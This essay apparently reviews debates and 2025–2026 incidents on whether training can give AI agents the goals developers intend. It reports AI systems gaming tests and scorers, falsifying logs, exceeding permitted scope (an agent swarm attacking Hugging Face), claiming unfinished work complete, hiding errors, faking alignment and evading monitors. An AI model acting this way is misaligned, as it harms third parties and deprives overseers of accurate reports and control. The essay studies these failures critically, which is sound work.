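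Byrnes also expects such selection to distort harmless goals. "It's good if the human is happy" turns into maximizing the probability that the human is happy, perhaps with drugs, and "it's bad to lie" turns into avoiding getting caught. He thinks that language models can't make discoveries by themselves, and that somebody will invent a different kind of AI that can, because such a system would be worth a fortune.

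### Disputes over what imitation can do

Commenters on the essay about ruthless superintelligence thought it misdescribed imitation. One argued that people invented writing, so a model that imitated people perfectly would also invent things. On this view, a model that can only rework its training text imitates people badly, so its limits are not evidence about the limits of imitation itself.

Byrnes answered that he doesn't think language models are shallow. He says they can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month. A model that read the diaries of a thousand students would pick up category theory and the students' usual misconceptions, but he claims it still couldn't found a new field.

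The commenter wondered whether a model might learn the process of invention from records of long projects. Such a model would pursue outcomes as people do, with social instincts, and needn't be ruthless. The commenter's example was capable adults who can't remember anything for more than an hour but keep obsessive notes. Byrnes replied that such people could never have invented linear algebra, since it takes more than an hour to get comfortable with a new set of concepts, however good the notes are.

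That may be a fair point about memory, but it doesn't address the suggestion about instincts. If models can learn to invent by imitation, they may learn niceness that way too. If they can't, they remain the kind of system whose niceness Byrnes himself takes as evidence. His pessimism applies only if someone gets models past human knowledge by training them on results, and that training overwhelms what they learned from people.

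Another commenter doubted that the swamping is inevitable, and gave better than even odds that developers can preserve a good character by continuing to train for it while the model learns. If later training on results adds 99 times as much as the original training, the original share falls to 1%, but if developers devote a tenth of all later training to character, its share never falls below a tenth. Share of training isn't the same as influence, and Byrnes would say that a model trained for success will find ways around an objective that measures character. Still, he was describing what happens when developers stop training for character, and they have an obvious commercial reason to continue.

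Yudkowsky, who often compares a language model to an actress, argues in one essay that these models are predictors, not imitators. Byrnes thinks this argument relies on how prediction works in people, who can expect something and then separately decide what to do about it. A pretrained language model has no separate step, because its prediction is its output. Byrnes seems right about pretraining, but Yudkowsky's objection gets stronger once further training rewards a model for using its predictions to achieve something.

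### Whether punishment can keep a model honest

A more hopeful commenter argued that a rule-breaker may get less reward than a rule-follower if opportunities to cheat are rare and the punishment is heavy enough. Human evolution was like this. People are good at spotting false friends, and most ended up with real affection for their friends rather than a talent for faking it. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than people can watch each other.

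The toy model can include a penalty. Suppose the shortcut scores 1 when nobody notices it and −2 when the check catches it. If the check catches it one time in five, its average score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the intended method's 0.5. If the check catches it one time in ten, its average rises to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The shortcut has the higher average whenever the chance of detection is below one in six.

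So the commenter's hope depends on detection keeping up with the models' skill at avoiding it. The commenter expects both to improve together. Byrnes expects a capable enough AI to work out what its overseers are looking for and behave accordingly, and he notes that language models already sometimes notice when they are being tested. He also thinks that a person with a ruthless desire for grandchildren could copy any behaviour that helps loving parents have them, so selection wouldn't favour real affection. In his view, evolution couldn't build that ruthless desire into people, and people aren't good enough at long-term planning to have made much use of it, whereas an AI company rewards its target directly.

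The commenter asked whether he would change his mind if the current approach still produced no psychopaths once reinforcement learning dominated. He first objected to the usual meaning of "dominated", because outcome-based training can use more computing power than pretraining while making few changes to the weights, since most of that power goes into generating attempts. He then named three results that would leave him confused, which he said is weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused by a well-behaved model trained on outcomes from random weights, with no pretraining. He would probably be confused by a well-behaved model trained on outcomes for so long that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might also be confused by good behaviour from a model with abilities that were astronomically unlikely in the pretrained one. These are real commitments,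 but they concern models far from any in use now, so no current model's good behaviour could count against his view of the future.

### Hubinger's worry about long tasks

In a presentation in early 2024, Evan Hubinger listed three ways a model might end up with bad motives and gave a probability that each would be catastrophic. He revisited the list about two years later in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

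| Route to misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up pretraining on its own | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| A lot of outcome-based training on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | Hardly begun, and still the most concerning |

A persona here is a character that the model learned from text and can play. Hubinger thinks modest amounts of reinforcement learning mostly select one of these personas, and that current training is still largely at this stage. Developers have strong commercial reasons to go further and train models for work like running a company. That work rewards gathering money and influence and staying in operation, and it requires a coherent agent that pursues long-term goals. Enough of this training would therefore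 create such an agent rather than select an existing persona.

The agent would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers don't alter its goals. Once it does this, its behaviour gets top scores whatever its goals are, so training on outcomes no longer corrects them and they can drift in any direction.

Hubinger's condition is about the length and kind of task. A model that has solved millions of short mathematics problems in training has had a lot of outcome-based training but has scarcely met his condition. Its good behaviour is some evidence against Byrnes's claim that conduct gets worse as this training grows, but hardly any against Hubinger's forecast. That makes Hubinger's forecast harder to refute today, though he has said which kind of training would test it. His example of a task that developers might train on is Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine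 business.

He gives another reason to expect trouble from more capable models, even without long tasks. A model can play an AI from fiction, or it can act out its best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. While the model is weak, the guess is poor and earns little reward. As the model improves, training increasingly favours the superintelligent character. That character might be good or bad, and a bad one would be much better at hiding that it is bad. He suspects that the melodramatic misbehaviour in current tests, such as blackmail, comes from models playing fictional AIs.

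### The case that more reinforcement learning has gone well

Garriga-Alonso disputes this based on the record so far. In his essay on alignment by default, he argues that models have become better at following developers' intentions as developers have applied more reinforcement learning. The classic prediction was that optimizing an AI for an imperfect target would make it value the wrong thing. He instead sees smart, slightly naive assistants and much less reward hacking than he would have expected. When models do cheat, he says, they usually know it's wrong and admit it when asked.

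One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, in which a simulated trading agent gets an illegal tip while its managers press it for results. Agents sometimes made the trade and covered it up. The rate fell to nearly zero when the system prompt strongly discouraged this, and rose to nearly 100% when the prompt strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent was guessing what its bosses wanted. That seems a reasonable reading, and the result is good evidence that instructions can aim a model, though it is less reassuring about situations for which nobody thought to write an instruction.

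Byrnes also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained a simple classifier to detect lies from a network's internal activity, then used it as part of the reward. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, even though the researchers never updated the detector to stop the model from learning to fool it. Byrnes thinks training against such a signal is a way to teach a model to hide its thoughts. The result suggests that this didn't happen quickly in one model. But a rare way of fooling the detector, like the rare shortcuts in the toy model, can take many rounds to spread.

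In a comment on Hubinger's post, Garriga-Alonso objected to the last steps of the argument about long tasks. He wrote that training starts with a model that reasons in human terms and that developers have already made fairly decent. It doesn't pick at random from all mathematically possible agents, most of which would perhaps fake good behaviour to protect their goals. He argued that changing the model's starting character would take a lot of selection, and that other models would be reading its reasoning while that happened.

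Hubinger replied that if a task rewards gathering resources and power, then every model that scores well on it will gather them. Decent characters in the starting mixture help only if they can score well too. But a decent character can do well at some long tasks, since an honest manager also builds up a company's cash and fights to keep it open. The danger is in tasks where a dishonest manager outscores an honest one because the scoring doesn't detect the dishonesty, and long tasks contain more that a check can miss.

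The sharpest objection in the comments on Garriga-Alonso's essay was about everyday use. One commenter said that models lie to him constantly. He had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF, and it made up ones that looked exactly like what he wanted. When he insisted on real ones, it made up more. He also described agents that fail at a hard task for several minutes, leave part of it undone and then report that everything works. Another commenter had watched Claude Code write a special case to make a failing test pass, without fixing the bug the test had found.

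Garriga-Alonso uploaded the same file and got short quotations that were in the text, but the model had taken them from copies on the web and didn't mention that it couldn't read the scan. He called this a reliability problem. Some readers agreed that the model was confabulating, with no intent to mislead, while others thought that inventions that always happen to please the user should be called something harsher. For aiming a model, the direction of its errors matters more than what they are called. If a model were only unreliable, it would sometimes report failure when it had succeeded. An agent that nearly always errs toward claiming success has learned to do so from a reward that was the same for finished work and work that only looked finished.

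### What laboratories have found about reward hacking

A commenter responded to the claim about good intentions by citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. When given coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the model hacked them 35% of the time, even when the prompt told it not to hard-code the tests' answers and asked it to say if the task was unreasonable.

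The prompt left little doubt about what the user wanted, and an honest report that the task couldn't be done would have satisfied it. In about a third of cases the model did something else. This counts against Garriga-Alonso's conclusion from the trading test that a model does what it's supposed to once somebody makes that clear. The rate isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats in ordinary work, because a shortcut is the only way to pass an impossible task.

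Anthropic also studied how learning to cheat affects a model's wider behaviour. In work published in November 2025, its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from the company's real production training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also became misaligned in situations unrelated to coding tests, and sometimes faked good behaviour for its trainers. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, calls the result "egregious misalignment", though he counts it among the problems that are still easy to detect. The study shows that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but it gives no estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers told the model about the cheats.

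The researchers found that much less of the misconduct spread when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a remedy called inoculation prompting. This permission shouldn't have made much difference if cheating had turned the model into a ruthless pursuer of rewards. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had linked cheating with being a bad character, and that the permission broke the link. The link most likely came from human writing, in which people who cheat tend to do other bad things too.

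This misconduct probably came from outcome-based training and imitation together. It fits Hubinger's worry about bad personas better than Byrnes's picture of a system that no longer relies on human examples, and a model trained from random weights would have had no such association to generalize from. It also weakens the idea that pretraining makes a model nice and reinforcement learning then wears that niceness away. Pretraining supplied a malicious persona as well as a helpful one, and a flawed reward helped determine which appeared. But giving the model permission to cheat doesn't fix the reward, so a developer who wants working software still has to find the flaw.

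Whether reward hacking grows with the amount of reinforcement learning is less clear than either side suggests. In the essay on the era of experience, Byrnes wrote of "small-but-increasing amounts of sociopathic behavior" as outcome-based training made up more of the training. Later in 2025, Garriga-Alonso wrote that each new release seemed to reduce the hacking. In early 2026, Byrnes told Liron that companies had more or less worked out how to limit the damage since early models such as OpenAI's o3. That June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often.

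The record fits neither a steady decline nor a steady rise, since both men saw improvement before that last result. The toy model offers one reason the record might go up and down. Each repair to a check lowers the shortcut's pass rate, but each new kind of task brings unrepaired checks. Models also get better at finding shortcuts. A higher rate of cheating could therefore come from more training on outcomes, worse checks or a more resourceful model, and the rate alone doesn't show which of these has changed.

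## What language-model agents did in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, agents with extensive outcome-based training were working alone for hours or days. These agents are far more like the systems that worry Soares and Byrnes than chat models are, so their conduct is better evidence about whether AI can be aimed. In individual cases, we can also examine details that a rate of cheating leaves out, such as what target people set, what target the agent's actions served, how hard the agent kept trying, and whether anyone managed to correct it.

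### GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's scores

METR gives agents tasks that require a result, usually working software, within stated rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often pursued a high score instead. In one task it used trial submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. It cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

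| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but the gap between them is still informative. Counting cheats as successes measures how long a task the model can get past the scorer, while counting them as failures measures how long a task it completes in the way METR wanted. The usual rule, which counts cheats as failures, may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve those tasks properly.

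METR was testing ability, not alignment, so we can't tell from this case how well firmer instructions would have worked. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found this partly reassuring, because misconduct this easy to see suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR also credits the company for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes improvement hard to recognise, since a better-aimed successor and a more secretive one would both visibly cheat less. METR says that telling them apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

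### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, the agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

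Two METR researchers and Greenblatt then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a message board on an internal server. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded private code. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

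Within hours of the board's start, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the named flaw. An agent aiming only for the right answer could have submitted the flag and stopped. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days on ways to fool this check by tampering with the software they had to attack, the scoring process or their own logs. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the flag alone would have been enough.

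Early accounts said the agents were looking for solutions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for them, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names the search for solutions as a main driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had the flag. Wijk and colleagues' finding identifies the target more exactly as a passing mark, since answers mattered to the agents only if the scorer would accept them.

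The investigators warn that their picture of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable. They could not read more than a thousand long transcripts themselves in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, do most of the reading. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

The agents were persistent enough to count as wanting something in Soares's behaviourist sense. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's technical report, these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

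No single target describes all the agents, though. Some deliberately ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, to send the others information about the scorer. But the agent that first proposed such experiments removed its own interference device near the end of its run, after estimating that the interference had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result. Another agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorization and carried on. Others refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't", and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

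OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to the improvised board. If so, its training helped give the agents a new source of targets that the company hadn't chosen.

Most of the deception was aimed at the scorer. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of a command it ran, but every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious experiment. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The most severe cases resembled one in which an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description. Unlike the patient, well-behaved deceiver in MIRI's warnings, the agents openly discussed in their reasoning what they were doing, apparently because they expected a program to judge them.

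### Where the behaviour came from and what stopped it

OpenAI traced the habit of looking for forbidden shortcuts to its own training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained and copied the original, and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the page had no setting for this. The agent gained full control of its machine, changed the time that way, and also received a reward. Such probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

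The shortcut spread this way in the toy model, and Byrnes expects the same from training on results. But the evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour, and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause.

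The early corrections blocked some of the agents' methods but did not change their aim. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. In late June, a security alert led staff to the same behaviour, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down the server, OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, which also wiped the board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to build a message board. OpenAI began to stop the runs on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun in earnest.

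OpenAI then locked away the internal model and paused some of its training. It restarted its largest suspended run on 28 August, under stricter security and safety rules. It is also expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task and then stopping or asking for help. In addition, it is building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. These remedies address the aim, but it is unclear so far whether they work. In September an agent in another training run got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions.

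A change of instructions had a bigger measured effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal prompt and surrounding program. This is good evidence that a heavily trained agent can be steered, and it fits Christiano's view that the prompt supplies much of the target. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent started the message board. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to show that its products are safer than its experiments.

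### Stopping too early and going too far

An agent that aims at a passing mark won't always persist, because sometimes the easiest way to look successful is to stop. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in 2026, Greenblatt describes this in his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large tasks, the models leave parts undone and report that they have finished. They play down problems, and on very hard tasks they often cheat without making that clear. He finds this worst on work that is hard to check with a program.

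Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program in a style that would let users interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed, since the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model described the leftover code as a way to keep everything compatible. When he asked whether it had carried out the rewrite, it said it had not.

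Greenblatt calls the pattern misalignment because of how the models behave around their failures, although incompetence could explain an unfinished rewrite by itself. When he asks whether they followed all the instructions, they usually admit at once that they didn't, so they had access to that information when they claimed success. They tend to skip the parts they are most likely to get wrong. When another AI points out a gap, they make excuses, such as a nonexistent shortage of time, but they are much more responsive to even a hint from a human user. They almost never volunteer that they may have done a poor job.

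The quick admissions are weaker evidence than they look, because a direct question may cause a model to check work that it hadn't checked before. A better case is one where Greenblatt had a model set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors, but the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later found the machines misconfigured, it turned out that the model had seen the errors, knew the script had failed, and left this out of its report.

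Greenblatt accepts that some of his examples may be problems of ability, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. He suspects that the models have a jumble of habits that did well in training and together act somewhat like a desire to appear successful, and he doesn't believe that they have coherent hidden goals. This jumble is close to the tangled mind that Soares expects people to build first. Greenblatt blames rewards for work that graders couldn't check properly. He thinks the problem would end in catastrophe if nobody solved it, partly because an AI might come to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods, until tampering with the people who judge it became worthwhile.

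He had some success correcting the models with checklists, reviews by other AIs, and a program that wouldn't let a model finish until it promised that the work was complete. Opus 4.5 sometimes promised this falsely. The final setup mostly solved the problem of unfinished work but made everything slower. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks incomplete, which he attributes mostly to its ability to hold more text at once. It also cheated much more, on some kinds of task more than half the time, though he had started to give it harder work. He pushes models to their limits in long unsupervised runs, so a programmer who works closely with one on ordinary code will probably see less of this behavior.

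OpenAI found that one of these faults can get better while the other gets worse. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after internal tests. When testers gave the model tasks with limits on what it could do, it went past those limits without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). But it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope and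 still let it push through obstacles.

With the failing test suite, for example, training on passed tests would reward the agent both for installing the missing package and for using the password. OpenAI's only successful correction for GPT-6.1 Astra so far has been to withhold the model while the company looks for the cause.

The model before it, GPT-6 Astra, has a mixed record. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and finds it better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it before release in simulated cyber work and got results that seem to conflict with OpenAI's assessment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared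 with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set.

Both results may be right. AISI switched off the usual safeguards and counted completed attacks, which a more skilled model will finish more often even if it is no more willing to try them. The model may also have realised that the scenario wasn't real. But skill doesn't explain why Astra acted outside the list in some runs where the instructions said that anything not on it was out of bounds. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope, decided that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden, and took it.

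OpenAI's finding of better conduct is also weaker evidence than it would be for a model whose reasoning people could follow. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that this model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and METR had warned that a drop in visible misconduct might mean a model had become better at hiding it. Nothing suggests that Astra is hiding anything.

### Failure to aim, badly set tasks or ordinary faults

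People who think aiming AI is hard can point out that OpenAI stated its target in plain words. The agents understood the words, and many noted that the attack was out of scope, but they still pursued a passing mark. Passing is close to the intended goal but not the same, which is the kind of near miss Soares predicted. Byrnes can add that probing increased with more training on results.

Other people would blame the tasks. Nobody at OpenAI meant to give agents unsolvable problems, and the great majority of agents on the message board had problems that no model had ever solved. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. Training had also rewarded agents for finding routes that nobody intended. On this view, the agents learned what developers had rewarded, and better tasks and rewards would produce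 better agents.

The two readings agree about the mechanism and differ about whether developers can fix it. Part of MIRI's claim was always that a training signal won't put the intended goal into a system, and OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every problem has a solution of the intended kind. The ExploitGym instructions weren't vague. An agent with the intended goal would have reported that its task was impossible, so a bad task doesn't explain why so many did something else. The production prompt's large effect favours the optimists, since it suggests that these models can give a task's limits much more weight when their instructions stress those limits.

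Some researchers see the same cases as ordinary faults that developers find and repair. Jan Leike told Transformer that Anthropic can improve its safeguards gradually as its models improve, and Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a fair example, since testing caught the fault before public release. Greenblatt, who is otherwise worried, said that basic methods of using AI to help supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected.

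Companies' system cards also show improvement. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin. Greenblatt doubts that it is a huge improvement for work like his. He argues that companies improve their models on the measures they have, and he thinks Anthropic also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 too favourably. He notes that Mythos still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when the instructions clearly forbade it, which he calls similar to earlier models. If that test is comparable to the one in which Opus 4.5 cheated 35% of the time, Anthropic has made some progress, but a model that breaks an explicit rule one time in five is still poorly aimed in that situation.

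Developers can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it. Everyone survived the Hugging Face attack, but it happened during testing, when failures should do little harm, and OpenAI didn't notice it for eight days. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that the specific problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the models then as his are for models now, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. He thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist in work that even experts struggle to check, where rewarding apparent success is hardest to distinguish from rewarding real success. If he is right, misconduct on easily checked tasks will decline whether or not developers have learned to give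 an agent the goal they intended, so the decline alone won't be evidence for either camp.

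## Whether anyone needs to build a strong optimizer

People want medicines, software and profits, and few care whether a strong optimizer produces them. If more limited systems could produce them, the claim that strong optimizers are hard to aim could be true but matter little. Ruthenis thinks limited systems will disappoint the people who pay for them, because the limits that make them safe also make them less useful.

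### One limit on ability and danger

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* describes language models as systems that react in learned ways and don't search through possible actions for the one that best serves a goal. A system that can't do this kind of search can't plot against anyone. It also can't run a long research project, which requires noticing what is unknown, working out how to learn it, and using the answer to choose the next question. The same limit therefore caps both risk and capability, and a developer can't remove one cap without removing the other.

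The argument establishes less than Ruthenis wants. If research and plotting use the same ability, a system that can do research can also plot. Its goals might still make it safe, just as surgeons have the skill to harm patients but rarely do. The ability may also be confined to one subject. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate and can't plot against its owner. If a system could search for proofs in the same way, people would get some of the benefits of research without the danger.

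### The 2023 prediction and the mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis predicted that language models were "not going to do anything really interesting", such as inventing whole new fields by themselves or revolutionizing technology. When a commenter pointed to the 2.2 million new crystals that DeepMind had just found with AI, Ruthenis answered that people had chosen the target and picked out the results. Trillions of people sifting the output of a random-text generator would eventually find great proofs too, he argued, but the credit would belong to the people doing the sifting.

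When the commenter asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he described an AI that runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software. It recognises the problem, builds new theory in layers until it has a solution, and finishes software that works. AIs would have to do this routinely, in most fields.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about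 90 years. The company claims that 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

OpenAI announced three more results in October. One proves that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the proof on 10 November.

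*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the computer-checked version of the fluid proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the checked version is still a solution. Despite these doubts, the prediction that language models would do nothing really interesting has failed.

The prediction about inventing whole fields has held up better. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, August 2026) sorted the AI results so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The fluid result is a counterexample. The Yang–Mills proof seems to be a new application, since it extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint he believed that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by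 the 1990s. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an earlier result in group theory similarly, and credits the model with superhuman patience in combining existing ideas.

These verdicts are provisional, because people don't yet understand all of the proofs. The physicists checked that the computer code proved the right statement, but they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page argument in ordinary language. No one can say whether it contains new concepts of the kind Ruthenis asked for until someone has read it.

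Success also varies a lot from field to field. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and METR could confirm that AI had found at least 18 of them. Discovery in mathematics had probably sped up too. But METR found no clear change in seven series that track improvements to algorithms, such as the speed of training a small language model or the strength of a chess engine. It warns that laboratories may be keeping some discoveries secret. Failures are also hard to count. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical results in the summer, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

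The comparison with random text is now less convincing than the rest of Ruthenis's case. In mathematics, a computer can now do much of the sifting by checking proofs, so a model and a checker can work for days without a person, though people still choose the problems. METR also cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

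Ruthenis allows for much of this in a later post, *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, where he argues that language models could automate formal mathematics without being generally intelligent. A human mathematician can consider about seven ideas at once and knows only what they have learned in one lifetime. A model can consider far more, and it may have learned an obscure theorem that fits the problem exactly, so it can recall and combine known ideas where a person would invent a new concept. Ruthenis still gives only a 5% chance that current models are already generally intelligent and a 10% chance that they will abruptly become so.

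This makes the mathematical record weak evidence against his theory, but it also weakens the shared-limit argument, because much valuable work now lies below the limit. He gives another 5% to a case in which models become dangerous without general intelligence. Models might automate their own improvement, where results are easy to score, and become extremely capable at familiar kinds of task while still lacking whatever people have. He thinks ordinary planning by billions of very fast copies might then be enough to defeat humanity, though he would bet against it.

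### Whether these are still the systems he described

Ruthenis said that language models would be safe at any size "as long as you keep the current training setup". Developers have since changed that setup by adding large amounts of outcome-based training. METR suggests that this change may explain why models started making discoveries. As late as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why they had made none.

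So his 2023 assurance of safety doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, and the discoveries of 2026 don't cleanly refute his forecast about models trained in the old way. He had expected that a change powerful enough to lift the limit on ability would also lift the limit on danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly support this, because they searched for actions that would earn a pass, which the models he considered safe couldn't have done.

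But these agents planned mostly in writing, while the systems Byrnes feared plot "deep within their minds". They also began as networks that predict human text, and Byrnes estimates that they still owe most of their ability to that stage. Today's agents therefore have the goal-directed search that he thought language models lacked, but nobody has shown that they plot in the hidden way he feared. They are close to the kind of system Greenblatt had suggested in reply to him.

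### Research without hidden plans

Greenblatt's first answer, that AIs no smarter than people could transform the world, doesn't by itself remove the danger. Another commenter pointed out that an AI only as smart as a person could still plot, and Ruthenis thinks an AI at the level of a human genius could probably kill everyone even if it couldn't improve itself. Greenblatt's point about weak single passes is more directly relevant to the danger, because a system that can plan only in readable text would find it hard to plot unnoticed.

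Suppose a model has to start with 7, add 5, double the result and subtract 4. A network has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. If it writes down 12, then 24, then 20, it can use each result in the next pass, and its layers no longer limit the total number of steps. One commenter proposed testing whether a model relies on this written working by changing the 12 to 13. A model that relies on the text will end with 22, while a model that still answers 20 has done the calculation without using the text. The longest calculation for which a model still gives the original answer is a rough measure of how much it can work out without writing it down.

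Greenblatt put the chance of automated research with such weak single passes at around 15%. The other 85% includes AIs that could plan out of sight but have no wish to harm anyone, so it isn't the probability of secret scheming. He said he would raise his 15% estimate if powerful agents with weak passes appeared. The Hugging Face agents didn't hide their plans, but they may have been able to, so their openness is only slight evidence that powerful agents with weak passes have appeared.

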